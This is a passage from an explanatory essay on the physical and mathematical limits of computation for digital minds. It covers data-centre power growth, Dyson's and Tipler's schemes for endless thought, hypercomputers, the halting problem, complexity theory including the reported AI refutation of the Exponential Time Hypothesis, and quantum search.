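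The largest sites grow faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Together, these rates imply that computing capacity per watt at the top sites has improved about 1.4-fold a year. If it keeps improving at this rate, chips will take more than 40 years to reach Forethought's ceiling. Sandberg extrapolated an older trend and expected computers to reach Landauer's limit around 2048.

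Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts available to its computers. That is more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2 is second with 946 megawatts, although it has more computing capacity than any other site. These estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of the two could be wrong. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

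If the largest data centre's power demand kept doubling every ten months, after about ten years it would match the whole world's current electricity generation. The trend must therefore end long before a data centre would need all the Sun's light.

### What runs short first

Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that chips of the present type could become about 200 times as efficient. If efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, chips would reach that limit in about 15 years, so other shortages will probably matter sooner.

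Large amounts of electricity are already hard to get quickly in one place. To power Colossus 2, xAI installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there. According to Epoch AI, chip production in 2025 was also limited by high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the parts of an AI chip together, rather than by the factories that made the processors.

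Heat becomes harder to manage as engineers pack hardware more tightly. The International Energy Agency expects that within a few years, a refrigerator-sized space in an AI data centre will draw as much power as 65 households at peak demand. Each rack of servers will have to shed as much heat as 30 gas boilers produce. Larger computers are also harder to cool, because doubling a computer's width, height and depth gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface through which heat can escape.

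Engineers could spread the hardware out, but then data has further to travel. Genewein and colleagues warn that as models grow, chips may spend most of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so adding processors helps less and less.

A very fast digital mind would be limited in both size and power. To think 10,000 times as fast as a person, it would have to fit within about 30 metres, because signals between its parts can't travel faster than light. If a brain's work takes 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, such a mind would need about a megawatt at 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule, which a data centre could supply and cool. If a brain's work takes 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, a single building would have to supply and cool a terawatt, which is more than a quarter of the world's electricity.

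## Could the universe allow an endless or infinite computation?

Limits on speed and power do not by themselves limit the total amount of thinking, because even a slow computer might run forever. Endless computation depends mainly on how the universe expands and cools. Completing infinitely many steps in a finite time is a more ambitious goal, and would need either steps whose duration shrinks toward zero or a very unusual arrangement of space and time.

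### Thinking ever more slowly

In *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) calculated whether intelligent life could survive forever on a finite store of energy. He assumed that consciousness depends on a brain's structure, not its material, so a mind could move into hardware suited to a cold universe. Digital minds could be conscious only if the same assumption is true.

Dyson's plan was for life to think more slowly as the universe cools. He proposed that an exact copy of a creature, but with every energy halved and in surroundings at half the temperature, would have the same experiences at half the speed. Quantum mechanics makes this plausible, because a system's rate of change is proportional to its energy, but he knew of no way to test it. Each thought would dissipate half as much energy, in line with Landauer's principle. Because the copy would also think at half the speed,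 it would run on a quarter of the power.

If the first thought uses one joule and each later thought uses half as much as the one before, the endless series uses 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 joules. Yudkowsky's doubling series has the same arithmetic, with time in place of energy.

Slowing down is not enough, because the mind also has to get rid of its heat. The power a cold body can radiate falls at least as fast as the cube of its temperature, while the mind's power use falls only as the square. Below a certain temperature, heat would build up faster than it could escape. For a society as complex as humanity, with as many electrons as the Earth's living things contain, that temperature is about 10<sup>−21</sup> kelvin. A society stuck there would use energy at a constant rate until none was left.

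Dyson's solution was for the mind to think in bursts and hibernate in between, while its radiator keeps losing heat. If the temperature and the share of time spent awake both fall in proportion to *t*<sup>−α</sup>, where *t* is the age of the universe, the average rate of thinking is proportional to *t*<sup>−2α</sup> and the average power to *t*<sup>−3α</sup>. Over all future time, the amount of thinking is infinite if α is at most 1/2, and the energy used is finite if α is greater than 1/3. Dyson chose 3/8. The table shows what this would mean for a mind that starts today at room temperature.

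| Age of the universe (today = 1) | Share of time awake | Experienced time so far (today's age of the universe = 1) | Share of energy used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 35% | 4 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 36 | 68% |
| 10<sup>8</sup> | 0.1% | 396 | 90% |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 0.0001% | 40,000 | 99% |

Thinking forever in this way takes as much energy as running at the original speed for eight times the present age of the universe. At the 200 watts Dyson assumes for one person, that is about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules, roughly what humanity uses in a year. A few hours of the Sun's output would be enough for all of humanity.

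The mind's computing power meanwhile falls towards zero. In the last row of the table, it thinks a trillion times more slowly than at the start, so this kind of endless thinking is almost the opposite of a speed singularity.

Memory is a harder problem because, as Dyson pointed out, the number of available atoms limits any digital memory. He thought immortality hardly worthwhile for someone who had to keep erasing old memories to make room for new ones. He suggested analogue memory instead, such as the angle between two stars, which an observer could measure to more and more digits as the universe expanded. The capacity of such a memory would grow with the logarithm of time.

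This does not help a strictly digital mind. With *n* bits of memory, it has at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible states, so it must eventually return to an earlier one. Unless new input or a random event changes what it does next, it will then repeat the same thoughts forever.

### A lowest temperature

Dyson's universe cools towards absolute zero. In 1998, however, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. They attribute this to dark energy, a little-understood property of empty space. In the simplest theory, dark energy is a cosmological constant, so its density never changes.

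A cosmological constant would defeat Dyson's scheme, as Krauss and Starkman (1999) showed in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*. Space would expand so fast that light from beyond about 18 billion light years could never reach us. This boundary, or horizon, gives off faint radiation, much as a black hole does, at a temperature of about 2.7 × 10<sup>−30</sup> kelvin. A mind could not stay colder than that without using energy for refrigeration. The energy needed to erase a bit would therefore stop falling at about 3 × 10<sup>−53</sup> joules, so a finite store of energy would allow only finitely many erasures.

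In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman (2004) estimated how much information could ever be processed. They imagined self-copying machines spreading out at almost the speed of light, turning matter into radiation and beaming it back to a central computer. Much of the matter is already too far away for its energy to get back, and the expansion of the universe weakens the beams that do return. The central computer could collect at most 3.5 × 10<sup>67</sup> joules, enough to process about 1.35 × 10<sup>120</sup> bits. If the machines instead computed where they were and sent back only the results, the total would be about a sixth of that, because each machine would have limited time before it lost contact.

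A single bit has to double about 400 times to reach 10<sup>120</sup>, so Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law, with a doubling every 18 months, cannot last more than 600 years. Without continued doubling, the same total could keep one mind running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for about 4 × 10<sup>96</sup> years, assuming ten erasures per FLOP. A reversible computer could do more with the same energy, but it would still have to erase its errors.

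Krauss and Starkman also argued that Dyson's scheme would fail in any universe that expanded forever. A hibernating mind needs an alarm clock, but a clock made from a finite number of particles will eventually break, and nobody would be awake to repair it. Spare clocks would postpone the failure, perhaps for an extremely long time, but could not rule it out.

Their most general argument is that a computer that gives off heat ends each computation with less energy than before. Infinitely many computations would therefore need an endless series of ever lower energy states, which no finite system has. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson answered that analogue computers could avoid this problem, but his scheme still fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. His answer also gives up digital computation, which a digital mind runs on.

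### What if dark energy is fading?

The lowest temperature exists only if dark energy lasts, and recent measurements have cast some doubt on that. In March 2025 the team behind DESI, an instrument in Arizona that maps galaxies, reported signs that dark energy has been weakening. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) gives the strength of the evidence for changing dark energy as 3.1 standard deviations (σ) when DESI's map is combined with measurements of the Big Bang's afterglow. Adding measurements of exploding stars gave between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on which catalogue of stars the team used. If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a 3σ deviation about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually require 5σ before claiming a discovery.

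The evidence was not much stronger by late 2026. After corrections to the star catalogues, *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) gives 3σ to 3.5σ for the combined data, and 2.7σ for an analysis that adds new measurements of distant hydrogen but leaves out the exploding stars. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) still describes the evidence as convincing. *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (2026) lists several analyses that call the evidence fragile, and one comparison of models that slightly favours constant dark energy. In an interview in Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026), the cosmologist George Efstathiou is confident that the DESI team has misinterpreted its data. According to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, the analysis of all five years of data is expected in 2027.

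If dark energy faded away completely, there would be no minimum temperature and no limit of 10<sup>120</sup> bits. Dyson's endless series of thoughts would then be possible again in theory, but the alarm clocks would still break and memory would still be finite.

The supply of energy would probably also remain finite. Krauss and Starkman considered dark energy that thins out as space expands. If it thins out slowly, the expansion keeps accelerating and most of the universe stays out of reach. If it thins out quickly, an infinite amount of energy may eventually come into view, but matter becomes sparse faster than any machine can extend its reach to collect it. They allow for one possible exception, exotic effects of gravity such as the creation of new universes, but they call it vastly more speculative.

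Schilling describes a remote possibility that dark energy could fade so much that gravity would take over and the universe would collapse in a "Big Crunch". A mind that had saved its energy for the distant future would then never get to use it. DESI observes only the past, so any such forecast depends on a theory of dark energy, and physicists have not agreed on one.

### Waiting for the cold

Even in a universe with a lowest temperature, a civilisation might get more computation from its energy by waiting. Space is now at about 3 kelvin, and in a little over a trillion years it will be about 10<sup>30</sup> times colder. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that a joule saved until then could erase 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits. They suggest this might be why nobody has seen aliens, as advanced civilisations may be aestivating (the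 summer equivalent of hibernating) until space cools. They accept that the total amount of computation would still be finite, because erasing a bit would always take some energy.

Charles Bennett, the pioneer of reversible computing, disagreed. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) point out that a computer can put disorder into anything that is not yet as disordered as it could be, so it does not have to send its waste heat into space. For example, heat flowing from a hot rock to a cold one can drive an engine that erases bits until both rocks are at the same temperature. The number of bits the engine can erase depends on how much more disorder the rocks can absorb, not on the temperature of the sky.

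If the civilisation keeps the waste inside matter that it controls, it loses nothing by computing now. Waiting helps only after it has taken over all the matter it can reach and used up all the order in it. Until then, every star left to burn unused wastes some of that order, which is a reason to act early. The reply seems to defeat the argument for staying dormant now, but the supply of order is still finite, because a finite amount of matter can absorb only a finite amount of disorder.

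### Tipler's Omega Point

The physicist Frank Tipler theorized that endless thought is possible in a collapsing universe. Life would spread throughout the universe and compute faster and faster as the universe collapsed, reaching infinitely many steps just as time ended, at what he calls the Omega Point. *The Beginning and the End* quotes the physicist David Deutsch's summary, in which space and time are finite but memory, energy and the number of computational steps are unlimited. The inhabitants would experience an endless future, although by an outside clock it would end at a definite time.

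Dyson had considered a collapsing universe and rejected it. As such a universe collapses, its radiation gets hotter, and a mind at that temperature thinks faster. If τ is the time left, the temperature rises in proportion to τ<sup>−2/3</sup>. The total amount of thinking before the end is then finite but takes infinite energy. A mind could think infinitely many thoughts only by running much hotter than its surroundings, which would also take infinite energy.

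Tipler proposed that the collapse could supply this energy. If the universe shrank faster in some directions than in others, radiation from different directions would have different temperatures, and life could run engines on the difference. Near the end, the difference would grow without limit. He also needed the collapse to leave every part of the universe in contact with every other, and he expected life to steer the collapse to achieve this.

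Observations that the universe's expansion is accelerating are strong evidence against Tipler's theory. The universe might still collapse if dark energy fades, but the theory requires a very particular kind of collapse. It also requires computers that keep working at any density and temperature, including conditions far beyond those that known physics can describe.

### The Zeno machine and Thomson's lamp

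A Zeno machine would complete infinitely many steps in one second, without needing the universe to end. It would take its first step in half a second, the second in a quarter, the third in an eighth, and so on. It is named after the Greek philosopher Zeno, who argued that a runner can never finish a race because he must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on.

In 1954 the philosopher James Thomson argued that completing such a series is logically impossible. He imagined a lamp with a button that turns it on if it is off, and off if it is on. Someone presses the button after half a second, again a quarter of a second later, and so on. Thomson reasoned that the lamp can be neither on nor off after one second, because every press that turned it on was followed by one that turned it off, and every press that turned it off was followed by one that turned it on.

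The philosopher Paul Benacerraf found the mistake in 1962. Thomson's description determines whether the lamp is on at every moment before one second, but not at one second itself. The lamp could be on or off at that moment without contradicting anything that happened earlier.

The philosophers of science John Earman and John Norton later completed the lamp thought experiment with a bouncing metal ball. If each bounce takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, an ideal ball bounces infinitely often in a finite time and then lies still. In their version, the ball works the lamp's switch whenever it touches the ground. The lamp ends up on if contact closes the circuit and off if contact breaks it, and both versions are consistent.

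The same applies to a computer. If a Zeno machine keeps switching one memory cell between 0 and 1, its program doesn't determine what the cell contains after one second. But if the machine searches all the whole numbers for one with a certain property, and turns on a light only if it finds one, the light shows after one second whether such a number exists.

Benacerraf's reply removes a logical objection, but it doesn't show that anyone could build the machine. If a switch has to move one centimetre, it would have to move faster than light at the 35th step. Smaller parts would only delay the problem. At the 143rd step, the machine would pass Gorelik's shortest possible step of about 10<sup>−43</sup> seconds. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, every halving of the step time also doubles the energy the machine must contain, and by the 169th step that energy would be equivalent to more than a kilogram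 of mass.

### Receiving the result of an endless computation

General relativity offers a way to observe an endless computation in a finite time without speeding up the computer. Two clocks that take different paths can measure different amounts of time between the same two meetings. In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, named after the philosophers David Malament and Mark Hogarth, a computer can run forever by its own clock, while an observer on another path needs only a finite time to reach a point where signals from every moment of the computer's run can arrive.

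*Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* (Etesi and Németi, 2002) works through an example with a rotating black hole. A computer orbits the hole, searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics, and sends a flash of light if it finds one. An observer falls into the hole on a path that avoids the singularity. A rotating hole has a second horizon inside the first, and the observer reaches it after a finite time on his own watch. By then, a flash from any point in the computer's endless future would have reached him, so if he has seen none, the axioms contain no contradiction.

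The trick doesn't work with an uncharged black hole that does not rotate. Real black holes do rotate, but using one as a computer has serious problems:

- **Memory.** An endless search generally needs endless storage. A computer with finite memory would start to repeat itself, and one that kept adding matter would eventually disturb the black hole it was orbiting.
- **Blueshift.** Infinitely many ticks of the computer's clock have to reach the observer in a finite time, so they must arrive faster and faster. The frequency and energy of the light rise in the same way. Earman and Norton warned in 1993 that late signals could therefore destroy the receiver, however faint they were when they left.
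- **Instability.** Stray light and other radiation would undergo the same blueshift. Its energy would build up at the inner horizon, and many physicists expect this to wreck the smooth region that the exact solution describes.

*Note on a reformulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* shows that no Malament–Hogarth spacetime is globally hyperbolic, so complete knowledge of the universe at one time would not determine everything that happens later. The physicist Roger Penrose conjectured that nature does not allow this failure of prediction in realistic conditions. If the strictest form of his conjecture is true, Malament–Hogarth computers are impossible outside idealised solutions.

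Etesi and Németi argue that a better design can avoid the obstacles earlier authors raised, and that the observer does not have to die to get the answer. Their argument concerns what general relativity permits in a thought experiment, and they set aside facts about the actual universe, such as how long it will last. But those facts matter for building the machine. The computer has to run forever, so it faces all of Dyson's problems with energy and memory. The black hole also has to last forever, but Dyson estimates that even a galaxy-sized one would last only about 10<sup>100</sup> years.

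### Unbounded or actually infinite?

Dyson's sleeper would have had only finitely many thoughts by any date, so the number would grow without limit but never become infinite. The same is true of Tipler's civilisation, since there is no time after the Omega Point at which anyone could look back on infinitely many steps.

| Scheme | Computing power | Total computation, if the scheme worked |
|---|---|---|
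| Dyson's hibernation | Falls towards zero | Unbounded |
| Waiting for a colder universe | Finite | Finite |
| Tipler's Omega Point | Unbounded as the end approaches | Unbounded |
| Zeno machine | Unbounded within one second | Actually infinite after one second |
| Malament–Hogarth computer | Finite | Unbounded for the computer, actually infinite for the observer |

The Malament–Hogarth computer never has to speed up, so even an actually infinite computation would not require infinite computing power if spacetime had the right shape. But a digital mind running on that computer would never experience the end of its own search. Only a separate observer, inside the black hole, could learn the result.

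## Which problems stay hard however much computing power there is?

Some problems cannot be solved by any program, however fast the computer, and others take so many steps that even an enormous gain in speed barely helps. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) describes the two theses that computer scientists use to define these limits. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that is computable. The Cobham–Edmonds thesis is that the problems computers can feasibly solve are those in the class P, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*<sup>2</sup> or *n*<sup>3</sup>.

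### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, given any program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. An argument that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936 shows that no program can do this in every case.

Suppose somebody had written such a program, *H*. It would then be easy to write another program, *D*, which takes the text of a program and does the following:

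1. It uses *H* to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
2. If *H* answers that the program would stop, *D* goes into an endless loop.
3. If *H* answers that it would run forever, *D* stops.

When *D* is given its own text as input, it runs forever if *H* predicts that it will stop, and stops if *H* predicts that it will run forever. *H* is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

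This proof doesn't depend on the computer's speed. A computer can always run a program and wait, and if the program stops, we know the answer. But a program that has run for a billion years might still stop tomorrow. A faster computer gets through more steps in the same time, but if the program is still running after any finite number of them, waiting hasn't shown whether it will ever stop.

A digital mind is software, so it cannot solve the halting problem: no single method can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For a related reason, no computer can exactly run AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. The halting problem doesn't imply that there is some particular program the mind could never understand. People often prove that a given program runs forever.

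The halting problem is solvable in principle for a computer with a fixed amount of memory, because the computer must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state. With *n* bits of memory, a program that has run for more than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps has already repeated a state and will never stop. But with 1,000 bits, enough for a short text message, reaching that point could take about 10<sup>301</sup> steps.

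### Problems with a proved minimum cost

In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns added a time limit to Turing's argument and proved the time hierarchy theorem. The proof uses a program that takes the text of another program, *n* symbols long, runs that program on its own text for at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, and gives the opposite of its yes-or-no answer. No program that always finishes within 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps can give all the same answers, because the two would disagree about that program's own text. The answer-reversing program needs only somewhat more than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, so at least one problem can be solved in that time but not within 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. The same reasoning works for other time limits.

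That problem is artificial, but some natural ones are just as hard. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess is one of them when played on an *n* × *n* board with no limit on the length of a game. The time needed to decide who wins from a given position grows exponentially with some power of *n*, whatever method the computer uses. The theorem covers ordinary deterministic computers but does not by itself cover quantum ones.

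It also implies nothing about chess on the standard board, which has about 5 × 10<sup>44</sup> possible positions. Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop could go through them all in a fraction of a second, but it would have far too little memory to store the results.

### What brute force gains

By the 110th doubling in Yudkowsky's series, computers are about 10<sup>33</sup> times as fast as at the start. The table shows how much this speedup helps someone whose old computer could just manage a problem of size 50.

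| Steps needed for size *n* | Largest problem before | Largest problem after |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | 50 | 5 × 10<sup>34</sup> |
| *n*<sup>2</sup> | 50 | 1.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| *n*<sup>3</sup> | 50 | 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| 2<sup>*n*</sup> | 50 | 160 |
| *n*! | 50 | 68 |

The last row, *n*! (1 × 2 × … × *n*), is the number of orders in which a salesman could visit *n* cities. If a problem needs *n*<sup>3</sup> steps, the largest manageable size is multiplied by 10<sup>11</sup>. If it needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, only about 110 is added to that size, one for each doubling of computing power. Exponential progress in hardware then produces only linear progress on the problem.

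In *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits*, the AI researcher Omohundro (2014) applied this to the entire observable universe. He used a slightly higher version of Lloyd's estimate, 10<sup>122</sup> operations since the Big Bang. There are about 3 × 10<sup>150</sup> strings of 500 bits, so even at one operation per string, the universe could have tried only about one in 10<sup>28</sup> of them. Omohundro concluded that a 500-bit secret key would be safe from any superintelligence that had to find it by trial and error.

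### P versus NP

Trial and error is the worst way to solve most problems, and nobody knows in general how much better the best way could be. This is the subject of the P versus NP problem. P contains the problems that can be solved quickly, and NP contains those whose solutions are easy to check, such as jigsaws and Sudoku (MIT Technology Review, *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science*, 2021). Every problem in P is also in NP, but as of early December 2026 nobody had proved whether the two classes are the same. Most researchers suspect that they differ, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023).

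The standard example is 3-SAT. Suppose you are planning a dinner, and each of your friends' demands mentions up to three people, such as "Anna must come, or Ben must come, or Carla must stay at home." A guest list satisfies this demand if at least one of the three parts is true. With *n* possible guests, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> lists. Checking one list against all the demands is quick, but finding a list that meets them all may not be. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

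If P equals NP and there is a practical algorithm for NP problems, a digital mind could find mathematical proofs about as easily as it checks them, on ordinary hardware. But P could equal NP without such an algorithm being practical, because P only requires polynomial time. An algorithm that takes *n*<sup>100</sup> steps on an input of size *n* meets that requirement, but it needs 10<sup>100</sup> steps when *n* = 10.

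Problems sometimes turn out to be easier than they looked. Mathematicians had known since the 1970s that testing whether a number is prime was in NP, and in 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur showed that it was in P.

Proofs of hardness are rarer, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes an important one from November 2026. An internal Anthropic model proved Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of P versus NP. The conjecture concerns the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Determinants can be calculated efficiently, but the proof shows that permanents cannot if the computation uses only addition and multiplication. An ordinary computer can also manipulate individual digits, so the theorem does not settle whether it could calculate permanents efficiently.

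### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P and NP differ, 3-SAT might need far fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a lower limit, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It holds that for some constant *c* greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst case. The constant can be small, but it must be the same for all algorithms. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains that finding a faster algorithm for each possible value of *c* would be enough to refute the hypothesis.

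*Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page in a list of open problems, gives the best running time proved before October 2026 as about 1.307<sup>*n*</sup>. For 100 variables (the guests, in the dinner example), this is roughly 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> steps, instead of the 10<sup>30</sup> needed to try every combination. Decades of work had lowered the base, but the running time still grew exponentially, which fitted the hypothesis.

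On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation that an AI model had found. By the companies' accounts in Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*, both models made the discovery on 16 October, and Anthropic's did so without human input. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the new running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, it is

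2<sup>O(*n* log log *n*/√(log *n*))</sup>

where the O hides a constant multiplier. The important part is the fraction log log *n*/√(log *n*), because it shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The exponent therefore eventually falls below *cn* for any *c*, however small. A stronger version of the hypothesis, known as SETH, fell at the same time.

Simpler proofs followed within days. A month later, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had a self-contained, 18-page proof.

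The fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.97 for a million variables and 0.32 for 2<sup>1000</sup> variables. The old record of 1.307<sup>*n*</sup> equals 2<sup>0.386*n*</sup>, so even if the hidden constant were 1, the new algorithm would be faster only above about 2<sup>560</sup> variables. Lloyd estimates that all the matter in the observable universe could store only about 2<sup>300</sup> bits.

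With the real constants, problems must be far larger before Anthropic's version would beat the old methods. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that this would first happen at around 2<sup>2,200,000,000,000</sup> variables. Majdoddin's improvements lower this crossover point to a number that still has about 2.6 billion digits. For the easier case of counting the solutions when there are only as many conditions as variables, they lower it to 2<sup>420</sup> conditions.

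The reason is that the algorithm spreads the problem over a set of linked tables and merges them level by level, and each further level squares the number of tables. The exponent falls only by a constant factor per level, about 1.4 in the best version. Starting from two tables, ten levels would cut the exponent 32-fold but involve 2<sup>1024</sup> tables. Majdoddin also proves that, under a simplified cost model, no algorithm built in the same general way can gain anything on 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2<sup>6000</sup> variables. Neither company presented its algorithm as one to run in practice.

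Much research had relied on the hypothesis. In his post on the Computational Complexity blog, Fortnow gives the example of cliques, groups of people who all know one another. If ETH were true, no method could find a clique of *k* people in a large crowd much faster than checking every group of *k*. Such results have lost their support, but Fortnow points out that they may still be true. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist in Santa Barbara, estimated that the news affected about 50 of his papers, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

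At least one result has since turned out to be false. Cluster Editing asks whether adding or removing at most *k* links can split a network into separate groups in which every member is linked to every other. Researchers had used ETH to argue that the time needed must grow exponentially with *k*. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that.

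Other problems are as hard as before. The new method does not help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for problems whose solution must form a single connected network.

Many of the old results can also be kept in a slightly weaker form. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, return to a hypothesis that Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It rules out solving 3-SAT in times such as 2<sup>*n*<sup>0.99</sup></sup>, where the exponent is a smaller power of *n*. The AI algorithms are not that fast, so the older hypothesis is still plausible, and results that relied on ETH usually weaken only slightly in the exponent. But it is also an assumption, and Brunner and colleagues suggest replacements in case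 it fails too.

ETH was a widely used conjecture that stood for 27 years before it fell, which shows the risk of treating such conjectures as limits on what a digital mind could do. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted it, said in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that he felt vindicated. By contrast, the undecidability of the halting problem, the time hierarchy theorem and the result about chess have all been proved. A cleverer mind could find new algorithms for many problems, but no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

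### What quantum computers add

Quantum computers are faster at some kinds of search. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that picks out one right answer among *N* candidates in about (π/4)√*N* steps. An ordinary computer that can only test candidates one at a time needs *N*/2 steps on average. For a million candidates, that is about 785 steps instead of 500,000.

The algorithm begins with a superposition in which every candidate has the same small amplitude, 1/√*N*. The chance of observing a candidate is the square of its amplitude. Each step reverses the sign of the right answer's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. At first, each step raises the right answer's amplitude by about 2/√*N*. After (π/4)√*N* steps, that amplitude is close to 1, and a measurement almost certainly gives the right answer.

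Around the same time, Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better. A quantum search through 2<sup>*n*</sup> candidates therefore still takes exponential time, about 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps. Making the computer 10<sup>33</sup> times as fast increases the *n* it can handle by about 220, compared with 110 for a classical search. The proof assumes that the computer can learn about the candidates only by testing them. Faster methods may exist for problems with structure, as they do for finding the prime factors of a number.

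Omohundro wrote that the universe could not search 500 bits even as a quantum computer, but this overlooks Grover's algorithm, which would need about 1.4 × 10<sup>75</sup> steps, far fewer than 10<sup>122</sup>. A single machine still could not finish in time, because it has to run the steps one after another. At Gorelik's limit of about 10<sup>43</sup> steps per second, they would take over 300 trillion times the age of the universe. Many machines could share the search, but a hundred would be only ten times as fast as one. A simpler way to fix the argument is to double the key to 1,000 bits, which raises the number of steps to about 3 × 10<sup>150</sup>.

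### Does complexity keep AI weak?

Some critics of singularity scenarios have used complexity theory to argue that more computing power will not make AI much more capable. The technologist Ramez Naam suggested that the difficulty of designing a mind might grow faster than the designers' ability. Suppose designing a mind twice as intelligent takes four times as much work, and a team with an intelligence of 1 can build a machine with an intelligence of 2. That machine can build one of 2.8, which can build one of 3.4, and so on, approaching 4 but never reaching it.

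The writer Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that such arguments depend on several assumptions, most of them doubtful. For example, Naam's calculation holds computing resources fixed, but a capable AI could probably get more. The theorems about hard problems also usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases, which people rarely need.

The travelling salesman problem shows that a problem can be hard in the worst case but manageable in practice. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. The remaining difference would hardly matter in practice, and removing it could take an enormous amount of computing. Researchers have also solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly, which was possible because typical cases are easier than the worst ones. Similarly, MIT lecture notes describe 3-SAT as often very easy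 in practice, although some real cases still take exponential time.

Constant factors matter too. Complexity theory ignores them by design, so the same theorem can apply to two minds even if one is a million times as fast. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that machines wouldn't need to solve NP problems efficiently to defeat humanity, only to have better rules of thumb than ours. Chess programs have had better rules of thumb than people for decades, although nobody has solved chess.

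Sometimes the best way to deal with a hard problem is to change it. Warehouse robots may be worse than people at finding their way, but the owner can paint lines on the floor for them to follow. Even Omohundro's key might not be safe from a mind that could steal it or persuade somebody to hand it over. Branwen notes that the US National Security Agency has got around encryption in many such ways without a mathematical breakthrough.

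This seems a convincing answer to the claim that complexity will keep AI weak, but the hard problems remain hard. An almost correct key is usually useless, and for some problems even a good approximation may be infeasible to compute. Brunner and colleagues show that if the 1990 hypothesis is true, no algorithm that runs much faster than exponential time can come within a certain percentage of the best solution to every 3-SAT problem.

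### If computing power were infinite

A machine that could complete infinitely many steps, such as the Zeno machine, would be a hypercomputer, whether or not physics allows one. It could show after one second whether any given program stops, so it could solve the halting problem for every Turing machine. It could also solve chess on a board of any size and find a cryptographic key of any length. Whether P equals NP would make no practical difference to anyone who had such a machine.

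But the hypercomputer has a halting problem of its own. Its programs can do everything an ordinary program can, and can also determine whether any ordinary program stops, yet some of them still run forever. If a hypercomputer program could tell which ones do, someone could use it to write a version of *D* for the hypercomputer, and the same contradiction would follow. A more powerful machine might solve this second halting problem, but it would then have a third, and so on without end. Turing described machines with extra powers of this kind in 1939.

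Whether twin primes ever run out is a question further up the series. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. To find out whether there is a pair above a million, the hypercomputer searches upwards and switches on its light if it finds one. To find out by searching whether the pairs ever run out, it would have to repeat this for every starting point, which would take infinitely many searches, any of which could be endless. One search could not settle the question, though a mathematician might settle it with a short proof.

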